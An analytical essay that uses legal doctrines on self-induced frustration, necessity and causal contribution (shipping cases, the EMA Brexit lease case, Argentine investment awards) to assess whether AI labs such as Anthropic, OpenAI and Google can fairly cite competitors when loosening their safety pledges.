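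The House of Lords disagreed in *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line v Imperial Smelting Corporation*, decided during the Second World War. Once the owners had shown that the explosion prevented performance, the charterers had to prove that the owners were at fault. The charterers could not, so the owners won. Viscount Simon, the Lord Chancellor, imagined a ship that disappears in a storm with everyone on board. He thought it would be absurd to make her owners prove that every member of the crew had been navigating with proper skill.

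This rule matters a lot when there is little evidence. If it applied to the labs, a critic would have to prove that a lab had itself caused the competition it was complaining of, and the lab could stay silent. But Viscount Simon's reason for the rule fits the labs badly. In his example, the evidence was lost when the ship sank, whereas a lab usually knows why it launched a product and what it expected its rivals to do.

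The *UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, a set of model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, reverse this burden. A party that wants to be excused for not performing must prove that the obstacle was "beyond its control" and that it could not reasonably have expected the obstacle when it made the contract, or have avoided or overcome it. Under these rules the owners of the *Kingswood* might have lost, because they could not explain the explosion.

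### The agency that had to leave London

The Canary Wharf case raised the question of whose choices count in deciding whether a party caused the change. The European Medicines Agency, the EU body that evaluates medicines, had leased offices in London for 25 years, until 2039, with no right to leave early. After the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU, the EU passed a regulation in 2018 that moved the agency to Amsterdam. The agency told its landlord that Brexit would frustrate the lease, arguing that EU law would bar it from using or subletting the building once Britain left.

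The High Court rejected that argument. Mr Justice Marcus Smith held that the agency still had the legal power to deal with its lease, and that English law would in any case disregard an incapacity arising under European law. He added that if he was wrong on both points, he would have found the frustration self-induced, because the Union could have made proper arrangements for the agency to wind down its position in London, but the 2018 regulation dealt only with the move to Amsterdam.

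The agency objected that it was not responsible for the Union's legislation. The judge replied that it could not rely on the regulation as the reason it had to leave and then treat the regulation's terms as irrelevant. He considered the agency "in its constitutional context within the European Union". By the same reasoning, a lab could hardly describe a launch ordered by its parent company as an outside event. A rival lab is different because the two labs share no common legal order and the rival takes no instructions from the first lab's side.

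The agency's lawyers also argued that a court should ignore anything a party did before the frustrating event. Mr Justice Marcus Smith disagreed, noting that the fishing company chose its licences before it lost the use of the *St Cuthbert*, and that Wijsmuller had committed its other barge before the sinking. He thought the name "self-induced frustration" slightly misleading, and took it to refer to things a party does after making the contract that remove ways of dealing with the event. A lab's launch could therefore count as such an act even if it came long before the pressure the lab now complains of. But the launch would have to come after the lab's pledge, because competition that already existed then is not a change.

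These remarks carry limited authority because the landlord had already won on other grounds. The agency got permission to appeal in March 2019, according to the law firm Wallace's *Brexit* (2019). The agency later sublet the offices and dropped the appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

### Fault and control

In the United States, the usual starting point is section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. It releases a party if an event makes that party's performance impracticable "without his fault" and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that no such event would happen. The official commentary counts deliberate wrongs, breaches of contract and negligence as fault, but not sensible business decisions.

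Wijsmuller would have had a better chance under this test. If it had not been negligent, the sinking was not its fault, and a court could have asked whether it had treated its customers fairly. The fishing company would probably still have lost, though for a different reason. Its choice between trawlers was not a fault, but it could have got the licence by asking for it, so performance was never impracticable.

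A lab that satisfies the fault test might still not be released. According to the commentary to section 261, parties do not ordinarily contract on the assumption that market conditions will stay the same. American courts have applied this strictly. In *Maple Farms v City School District of Elmira*, a 1974 New York case, a dairy had promised to supply schools with milk at a fixed price. The price of raw milk then rose by nearly a quarter. The dairy had not caused the increase, but the court still held it to its price because a fixed price exists to protect the buyer from that risk.

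The UNIDROIT Principles are more generous about hardship. If events fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, the disadvantaged party can ask to renegotiate, and a court can eventually adapt or end the contract. The events must again be beyond that party's control, and it must not have assumed the risk of them. Control is broader than fault, so a party's lawful and careful decision can defeat its claim. But a party can influence an event without controlling it, as the bakery did when its advertising led its rival to start baking earlier. The text of the Principles does not specify how much influence amounts to control.

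### Profiting from one's own wrong

Treaty lawyers explain their bar on self-induced change by the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. English judges have recently made clear that this is not a general rule of contract law. The case concerned three buyers who agreed in April 2020 to buy three tankers, for $17.4 million, $19.4 million and $12.6 million. Each buyer had to pay a ten per cent deposit into an account with a third party once that party confirmed that the account was open. The buyers failed to supply the documents needed to open the accounts, then said that no deposit had ever fallen due.

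The sellers argued that the buyers could not benefit from their own breach, and that the law should treat the accounts as if they had been opened. The Supreme Court rejected this in November 2025, as Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter (2025) reports in its note on *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury November*. The sellers could claim damages for the missing documents but not the deposits themselves, a difference of almost $5 million. The insurer Steamship Mutual's *Deposit Denied* explains that the ships were worth more than the buyers had agreed to pay, so the sellers had no loss to claim for.

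The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Court found no "universal principle" of interpretation that stops a party from taking advantage of its own wrong. The idea remains a maxim for particular situations, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price* also notes. In April 2027, the UK Supreme Court will hear a related dispute about whether sellers who cancel can recover unpaid deposits in full as compensation. The judges in *King Crude* left that point open, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Oktan Energy and another (Appellants) v Maersk Tankers Singapore Pte Ltd (Respondent)* (2026).

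*King Crude* was not a frustration case, and it probably leaves the choice test intact. Lord Wright spoke of the fishing company's "own default", but the company had wronged nobody by choosing its licences. Its claim failed because frustration requires an outside event, and a party's own choice is not one. After *King Crude*, however, critics of the labs cannot simply argue that a lab must never benefit from a situation it created. They have to show that a specific rule takes the excuse away.

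### A company that provokes its own competitors

None of these cases concerns a party that lawfully increased competition in its own market and then sought release because of it. One reason is that such a plea would usually fail regardless of who caused the competition. In the Canary Wharf case, the High Court explained this with two disputes from 1902, when King Edward VII's illness postponed his coronation. A man who had hired a flat on Pall Mall to watch the procession was released, because the deal's whole purpose was the view. A man who had hired a boat to sell trips round the royal fleet was not released, because the fleet was still there to visit, even though he had lost customers. The judge suggested that if a lower price would have removed a party's complaint, the party has only made a bad bargain.

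A lab is like the man with the boat if it says its pledge has become too expensive, but closer to the man with the flat if it says, correctly, that a pause no longer protects anyone.

Pressure from a competitor does not normally release a party from its contract. In *CTI Group Inc v Transclear SA* (2008), a buyer planned to import cement into Mexico, where the producer Cemex dominated the market. Cemex put pressure on the seller's suppliers, first in Indonesia and then in Taiwan, and both refused to deliver. The Court of Appeal held that this did not frustrate the seller's contracts, because the cement existed and the seller had taken the risk that its suppliers would change their minds. The seller had a stronger case than most labs could make, since a competitor's reaction had actually stopped the goods from arriving. But the buyer's plan had provoked Cemex, so the judges had no reason to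 ask whether the seller had caused the problem itself.

The choice test is closest to the missing case because it applies to lawful and commercially sensible conduct. The breach and fault tests require some kind of wrongdoing, which an ordinary product launch may not involve. The choice test is easiest to apply to the lab's last decision, to loosen the pledge. A lab that can still hold back a model but prefers to keep its place in the market resembles the company that could have licensed the *St Cuthbert* but preferred its other ships. On that view, the lab loses whether or not it helped start the race.

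The test is harder to apply to the launch itself. In the trawler case, the minister did what the company asked, so the company's choice determined the outcome. A lab's rivals make their own decisions, and some might have sped up anyway. To hold the launch against the lab, a court would have to extend the rule to choices that make an event more likely but don't determine it.

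## How large must a party's share in the cause be?

A company accused of starting a race can nearly always name others who helped to start it. Under the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state does not meet an obligation, a state cannot excuse itself this way if its own contribution was substantial. Deciding what counts as substantial is hard. Tribunals judging the same economic crisis in Argentina reached opposite conclusions about Argentina's share in it.

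### The contribution test

In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no other state protested. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of *necessity*, a plea a state can make when setting aside an obligation is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Other states might have been less tolerant if the tanker had hit the rocks because Britain had failed to keep a lighthouse lit.

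The Commission covered such cases in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Article 25(2)(b) bars the plea if "the State has contributed to the situation of necessity". Read literally, this would bar the plea even for a state that had played a tiny part. The Commission's commentary therefore requires the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The dark lighthouse would probably meet this threshold, but a misprint in a British tide table probably would not. Hungary's plea of necessity in the dispute over the Danube dams would have failed under this rule, the contribution test.

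Article 23 covers *force majeure*, where an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. The usual example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. A state loses this plea under Article 23(2)(a) if the situation "is due, either alone or in combination with other factors, to the conduct" of that state. So here too, a state can lose the plea even when there were other causes, but the commentary is more lenient. It requires the state's role to be substantial, and it allows the plea if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith, through something it might with hindsight have done differently, as long as this did not make the event any less unforeseen.

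The commentary on necessity does not repeat that allowance. The Commission explained that it had worded the bar on necessity more categorically because necessity "needs to be more narrowly confined". A state pleading force majeure had no real choice, whereas a state pleading necessity could have met its obligation but decided that too much was at stake. A lab that cites its competitors is like the state pleading necessity, since it could still hold its model back.

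The bars on pleading force majeure and necessity both refer to a state's conduct, and neither requires a breach. The commentary presents the force majeure bar as an analogy with the treaty rule on impossibility, which requires a breach, so the Commission widened the rule when borrowing it. A state can therefore lose either plea through lawful acts, as Hungary's case showed for necessity.

The Articles do not assign the burden of proof, but the commentary puts it on the state seeking the excuse, partly because that state is often the only one that knows all the facts.

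### One crisis, several verdicts

Argentina had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising tariffs calculated in US dollars and adjusted for American inflation. Its economy began to slow in 1998. By December 2001 almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and nearly half the population lived in poverty. Dozens of people died in riots and looting, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. In January 2002 the government passed an Emergency Law, drafted in six days, that ended the dollar tariffs.

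American investors claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. They brought their cases to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that sets up a separate tribunal for each dispute. Argentina pleaded necessity and blamed the crisis mostly on events abroad, while the investors blamed Argentina's own policies.

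CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, won its case in 2005. The ICSID tribunal thought both explanations one-sided, because crises of this kind usually have domestic and international roots. It quoted the Commission's threshold and held that Argentina had reached it because government policies had "significantly contributed" to the crisis. It held that external factors had added to the difficulties but did not exempt the state. The tribunal also found that Argentina had had other options, so the plea would have failed even without the finding on contribution.

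The tribunal that decided Enron's claim in 2007 reasoned in much the same way. It placed the truth "somewhere in between" the two accounts and inferred that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis. It added that no single administration had caused the crisis, but that "the State must answer as a whole". On that view, a change of management would hardly free a company from responsibility for an earlier launch.

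The fact that a crisis had both domestic and foreign causes is weak evidence that the state contributed substantially to it. Argentina's crisis would have had both kinds of cause even if the country's policies had accounted for only a twentieth of it. The CMS tribunal did at least say that the policies went back to the 1980s and 1990s, but it did not explain how much difference they had made.

In 2006, between these two awards, another ICSID tribunal reached the opposite conclusion about the same events in *LG&E v Argentina*. It found "no serious evidence" that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and held that the investors had not proved otherwise. It excused Argentina from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and left the investors to bear their losses for that period. The tribunal also gave Argentina credit for trying to slow the crisis by every available means. That is weak evidence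 that Argentina hadn't caused the crisis, because a state that had caused one would also have reason to try to slow it.

Much of the disagreement is about who had to prove what. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises*, a journal article comparing the two awards, argues that the LG&E tribunal misconstrued the burden of proof, and the Commission's commentary supports this criticism. The tribunal's approach has some merit, though. A state that pleads necessity must prove the emergency, but a tribunal can treat the state's own contribution to it as an exception that the other side must prove. The House of Lords took that approach in the case of the *Kingswood*, a ship whose boiler exploded.

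The tribunals also differed over which rule they were applying. Article XI of the investment treaty was an emergency clause that allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security and did not mention a state's contribution to the emergency. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on this clause and used the general law of necessity as support. The CMS and Enron tribunals read the conditions of the general law into the clause. In 2007 a committee reviewing the CMS award called that reading a manifest error of law. A party that has written an emergency clause may therefore have a wider excuse than the general law allows, depending on how a tribunal reads the clause.

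In *Continental Casualty v Argentina*, a 2008 case about an insurance company's investments, the ICSID tribunal considered whether different policies could have averted the crisis earlier and whether Argentina had contributed to the necessity. Argentina's defence still succeeded against most of the claims. Vis-Dunbar (2008), in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*, reports that the tribunal dismissed all but one of them and awarded $2.8 million of the $112 million the investor sought.

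### Why the Enron award fell

Argentina asked ICSID to annul the Enron award. An annulment committee cannot overturn an award just because the tribunal got the law wrong, but it can if the tribunal failed to apply the relevant law at all. The committee in this case decided that the tribunal had failed to apply it.

According to ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), the tribunal had based its finding on a report by Sebastián Edwards, an economist whose evidence the investors relied on. Edwards thought that external shocks had played a minor role in the slowdown, and that Argentina's "misguided" policies had greatly amplified their effects. The committee objected that the tribunal had treated his answer to an economic question as if it settled what "contributed" means in law, though it did not say his answer was wrong.

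The committee pointed out that the word could have several meanings. On the most literal reading, any causal link, however small, would bar the plea, even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result. The tribunal seemed to require more, because it had described the rule as a way of stopping a party from taking legal advantage of its own fault. But then it needed to decide whether fault meant deliberately causing the crisis, or whether recklessness, negligence or something less would be enough. It should have found the facts, applied the legal elements to them, and only then reached a conclusion, but it never applied the legal elements.

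The tribunal had also found that Argentina's measures were not the only way to deal with the crisis. The committee annulled that finding too, because the tribunal had again relied on Edwards, this time for the view that other policies were available, without deciding what "only way" means in law. The committee did not choose between the possible meanings of "contributed" or decide whether Argentina had contributed. Only a new tribunal could do that, so the annulment is not an endorsement of the LG&E award. It does show that a critic needs more than a causal account. A historian who concludes that one product launch set off a race has supplied facts for the first step, but someone still has to say what kind of contribution should count.

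### Four firms and two tests

Lawyers usually begin with the *but for* test, under which an act is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened but for the act. The test works well when the cause is a single barge or a single boiler, but it fails when an event has more causes than were needed to produce it.

Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, could each launch a new product, and any two launches are enough to start a race. All four launch in the same week, each for its own reasons. Without A's launch, the other three would still have started the race, so A was not a but-for cause. The same is true of B, C and D. By the but-for test, then, no firm caused the race, even though it would not have happened if none of them had launched.

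The *NESS* test (necessary element of a sufficient set), which the legal scholar Richard Wright named in the 1980s, was designed for this problem. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a group of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the event. A and B together are enough to start the race, but B alone is not, so A is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other three firms, since each firm belongs to three of the six sufficient pairs.

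The firms in this example act independently. In a real market one launch may provoke another, and then the but-for test can give a different answer:

| What happened | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| Only A and B launch, independently | A and B | A and B |
| All four launch independently | None | All four |
| A's launch provokes the other three | A | All four |
| A provokes B, while C and D launch independently | None | All four |

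In the third row, removing A removes every launch, but removing B still leaves three. In the last row, A provoked a rival, but C and D would have started the race without A or that rival. To show that A was a but-for cause, a critic therefore has to show both that A alarmed a competitor and that there would not have been enough independent launches to start the race anyway.

Neither test measures a firm's share. Suppose a race starts once firms have spent $100 million on new products. Three firms spend $33 million each, and a fourth spends $1 million. Without the fourth firm's money, the total would be $99 million and the race would not start, so that firm is as much a cause as the others under both tests, even though it spent only 1% of the money. The Commission's phrase "incidental or peripheral" suggests that size matters, in which case this firm might keep its excuse, but the commentary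 does not discuss such a case.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of responsibility in 2004. We count how many other acts we would have to take away before the act in question became decisive, add one, and divide one by the total. When all four firms launch independently, we have to take away two others before A's launch matters, so A's degree of responsibility is one third. With forty firms it would be one thirty-ninth. This is a sensible way to describe dilution but an awkward rule for excuses, because a firm's responsibility would shrink as more rivals joined in. The measure would also give full responsibility to the firm that spent $1 million.

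To apply the contribution test, a court has to find a causal link and then judge how much the claimant's part mattered. When several causes overlap, NESS is a better guide to the causal link than the but-for test. Under the but-for test, all four independent firms could claim the race as an excuse, because each would be right that the race would have happened without it.

### Existence, timing and severity

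A party may have made a race happen sooner or made it worse. The examples so far cover only whether a race happens at all.

Suppose the four firms launch independently but on different dates: A in January, B in March, C the following January and D the following April. The race starts in March, when B becomes the second firm to launch. Without A, it would have started ten months later, when C launched. The same is true without B. A and B therefore each caused the race to start ten months earlier, but neither caused the race to happen at all. C and D did not contribute to the start, because the race was already under way when they launched.

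Each firm may still have made the race fiercer. Suppose each has pledged to test every new model for four months before release. With three firms in the race, each has to release a new model every six months to keep up, which leaves time for the tests. When a fourth firm, D, joins, each has to release one every three months, which is too short for the tests. The pledge would have remained workable if D had stayed out. The same is true of each of the other firms, so all four are but-for causes of the pressure that makes the tests impossible.

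A claimant's share in the cause therefore depends on what it is complaining about. If a firm says it had no time to prepare, we need to know whether it made the race start earlier. If it says the pace has become unbearable, what matters is whether it raised the pace, and evidence about who launched first may not help much.

The Argentine cases mixed the question of where the crisis came from with the question of how severe it became. Edwards's remark that domestic policies had amplified external shocks was mainly about severity. The CMS tribunal took the opposite view, that the crisis had its roots in government policy and foreign factors made it worse. The LG&E tribunal's point about Argentina's efforts to slow the crisis also concerned severity, and did not answer the investors' argument about where the crisis had come from.

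The text of Article 25 gives some reason to count all three kinds of contribution. A state can plead necessity only if the peril is grave and imminent, so the peril's severity and timing are both part of the "situation of necessity". A government that turns a slump into a collapse has helped to create that situation, even if the slump came from abroad. But the Enron committee warned that policies which "led to or amplified" a crisis are not necessarily a contribution in law. A court would still have to decide whether the amplification was substantial.

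A party's responsibility for starting a race early may also lapse with time. If A gives up its pledge in June of the first year, it is relying on a race that would not yet exist without its own launch. If A does so two years later, it can fairly reply that B and C would have started a race by then. That reply is weaker if the early start had lasting effects, for instance if rivals used the extra ten months to raise money and hire staff, and so developed faster than they otherwise would have.

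## Which pledges have AI labs loosened by pointing to competitors?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each loosened a public commitment and cited competition as one reason. Anthropic's pledge to pause was the most explicit of these commitments, and the company has explained its change in the most detail.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, no other AI company had a comparable document. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund.

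Suppose a new model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and the filters to block such requests need another six months of work. Under the 2023 policy, the lab would have to delay the model's release until the filters were ready, even if a rival released a similar model in the meantime.

The policy's one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Losing customers to an ordinary competitor would plainly not qualify.

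Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of the policy. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds soon without "equivalent" safeguards. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be near. If Anthropic used it, the company would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

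This was a competitor clause, which lets a lab loosen its pledge, or requires it to tighten it, depending on what rivals do. Anthropic put it in a footnote, where readers could easily miss it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) omits it from the most notable changes made in October 2024, when the second version appeared. The same entry describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with an equally unqualified statement of the pledge.

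Anthropic also loosened the policy for reasons unrelated to competitors. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Critics may disagree with these decisions, but the objection that Anthropic caused the race doesn't apply to them, because Anthropic didn't use the race to justify them.

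### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans, which include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It hopes to promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

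Anthropic now lists the most demanding safeguards among its recommendations. One is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another concerns models that automate AI research. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now recommends that developers make a strong case of this kind once a model reaches a higher level of capability, but it doesn't promise to do so itself. It kept all the safeguards it already had in place, so the loosening affects future models.

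Anthropic's main argument was that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, which it called a collective action problem. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", and kept that wording unchanged in July 2026. This is a limited concession, because the situation could not have arisen if nobody had paused, however careless the other labs were. But Anthropic did concede that it gave up the pledge before ever having to pause under it while less careful rivals continued.

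When Jared Kaplan told TIME that competitors were "blazing ahead", he was talking about speed. The written policy, like the old footnote, is mostly about rivals without strong safeguards. A rival that moved quickly but carefully would fit Kaplan's complaint without triggering the footnote. The difference matters for self-induced change because a lab's launch can easily make its rivals hurry, while their safeguards depend more on their own decisions.

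Anthropic also had reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much work the existing protections had taken, and claimed that the most demanding security standards were not yet possible. These problems would exist without a race, but a company with no competitors could respond to them by waiting, so they are hard to separate entirely from the argument about competition.

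Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused when necessary, but it believed pausing would make it fall behind. It could also have kept the pledge and used the footnote, but that would have given it an incentive to play down how much risk its models added. Williams and Freund thought it more honest to drop the pledge and explain why. They were also less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

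This is a good argument for candour about a company's constraints, but it does not address who created those constraints. Williams and Freund also worry that other labs will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, Anthropic will have helped cause the low standards it said it feared.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the footnote with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, either because they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or because automation has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The table lists the three scenarios in the July 2026 version, followed by a case they don't cover.

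| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
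| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several labs are close together and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the kind of race Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision open.

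The rewrite also changed what happens when nobody knows how careful a rival is. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals proved lax. It now starts from a lower level and must do more only when it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In those cases, it can usually proceed without the stricter safeguards that the old policy would have kept in place.

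Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead is open to self-induced change. If the company were a year ahead and released a product so impressive that its rivals doubled their spending, its lead could shrink to two months, and the commitment would lapse partly because of Anthropic's own release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The lead could also shrink without such a release, since rivals would catch up while Anthropic waited.

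Anthropic has a special procedure for decisions that rely heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the dangers other models already pose. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If Anthropic accepts that the industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It does not have to discuss how its own releases have affected its competitors. Requiring this would be useful because the company would have to apply something like the contribution test to itself.

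Anthropic also decides what counts as highly capable. In February 2026, its test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, it was comparing the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. It also specified that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage halved it again, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It did not cite competition as a reason for the revision, but the revision affects when its commitments about competitors begin.

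### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators within the company but will not slow development on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to apply across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic therefore cites its rivals to the public as a reason for not pausing and to investors as a reason for accelerating its research. If the plan works, it will presumably put more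 pressure on those rivals.

Anthropic warned in an amended filing on 2 November that it might rewrite its safety policy, according to *Anthropic* (2026), from the daily briefing Ghosts in the Machine. It also warned that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by 10 November Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

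Outsiders were unsure too. Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

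Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model uses the same threshold, so the commitments about competitors may already apply. But the definition refers to a particular model, while the November decision was about future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training. But it weakens any claim that competition leaves a lab no choice, because Anthropic could evidently hold back a product when it wanted to, nine months after dropping its promise to do so.

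### OpenAI's secrecy and its competitor clause

OpenAI cited competition much earlier, when it released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, its architecture, the computing power used to train it and how the company had put together the training data. OpenAI gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

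When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in 2015, they wrote that they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. This was closer to a statement of values than a promise to publish everything. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but it did not mention competition as a reason. The GPT-4 report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke a pledge, but it is good evidence that the company was treating rivals as a reason for secrecy within four months of launching ChatGPT.

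OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, is closer to Anthropic's. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI pledged not to deploy a model if its risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

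The last condition limits how far labs can lower their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. OpenAI and a second lab with the same clause both score 8, and a careless newcomer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI and the second lab could each drop to 4, but neither could then cite the other's drop as a reason to go down to 3, because each must stay above the newcomer. The clause still allows a large drop, and it does not require OpenAI to ask whether its own launches prompted the newcomer to hurry.

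### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post that day, its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

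Manyika and Hassabis's post was mainly about competition between countries, whereas Anthropic's argument was about companies. Google can more plausibly say that it did not start a rivalry between states, although its own research is part of what those states are competing over. But its explanation is also weaker than Anthropic's, because Manyika and Hassabis did not show that other countries' actions made it necessary to drop those particular limits.

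Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, on the same day. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This competitor clause is very loose, because Google did not specify what rivals would have to do, or fail to do, before it could decline to adopt the protocols. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its rewrite a year later between what one company can promise and what it can only recommend.

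### Using a clause and withdrawing a pledge

A lab can loosen its safeguards by using a competitor clause that was in the pledge from the start, or it can withdraw a pledge it had presented as unconditional, as Google did when it removed its weapons pledge.

On balance, Anthropic's rewrite was also a withdrawal. A footnote to the old pledge covered the case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic did not use it or identify such a rival. It replaced the whole policy, after years of describing the pledge without mentioning that condition.

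OpenAI's clause is harder to classify. If OpenAI used it to lower the safeguards on a new model, it would be acting on a term that had been public since April 2025. But the 2023 framework had no such term, so adding the clause loosened the pledge for people who had relied on that framework. The wider footnote that Anthropic wrote in 2024 likewise loosened its pledge for people who had relied on the earlier version.

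Self-induced change matters more when a lab withdraws an unconditional pledge than when it uses a competitor clause. An unconditional pledge has no term that releases the lab, so the lab has to argue that changed circumstances excuse it, and the legal limits on self-induced change apply to that argument. A lab that uses a competitor clause does not need the argument, because the clause was already part of its promise. Wijsmuller, the carrier whose barge sank, did not need it either when it relied on its own cancellation clause.

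A lab's own conduct can still undermine its use of a competitor clause. The Court of Appeal read Wijsmuller's clause as not covering accidents that reasonable care could have prevented, and competitor clauses could be read similarly. Most people would take OpenAI's clause to be about a reckless rival, and would not expect it to cover one that OpenAI had deliberately provoked into recklessness.

Suppose a lab announces an early launch date because it knows a smaller competitor will rush out an untested model to be first. It then cites the untested model as a reason to lower its own safeguards. The lab may satisfy the wording of the clause, but it deliberately created the condition that releases it from its pledge. The objection is much weaker if the lab released a popular product and a rival decided two years later to skip its own safety tests. The rival controlled those tests, and its carelessness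 is the kind of risk the clause was written for.

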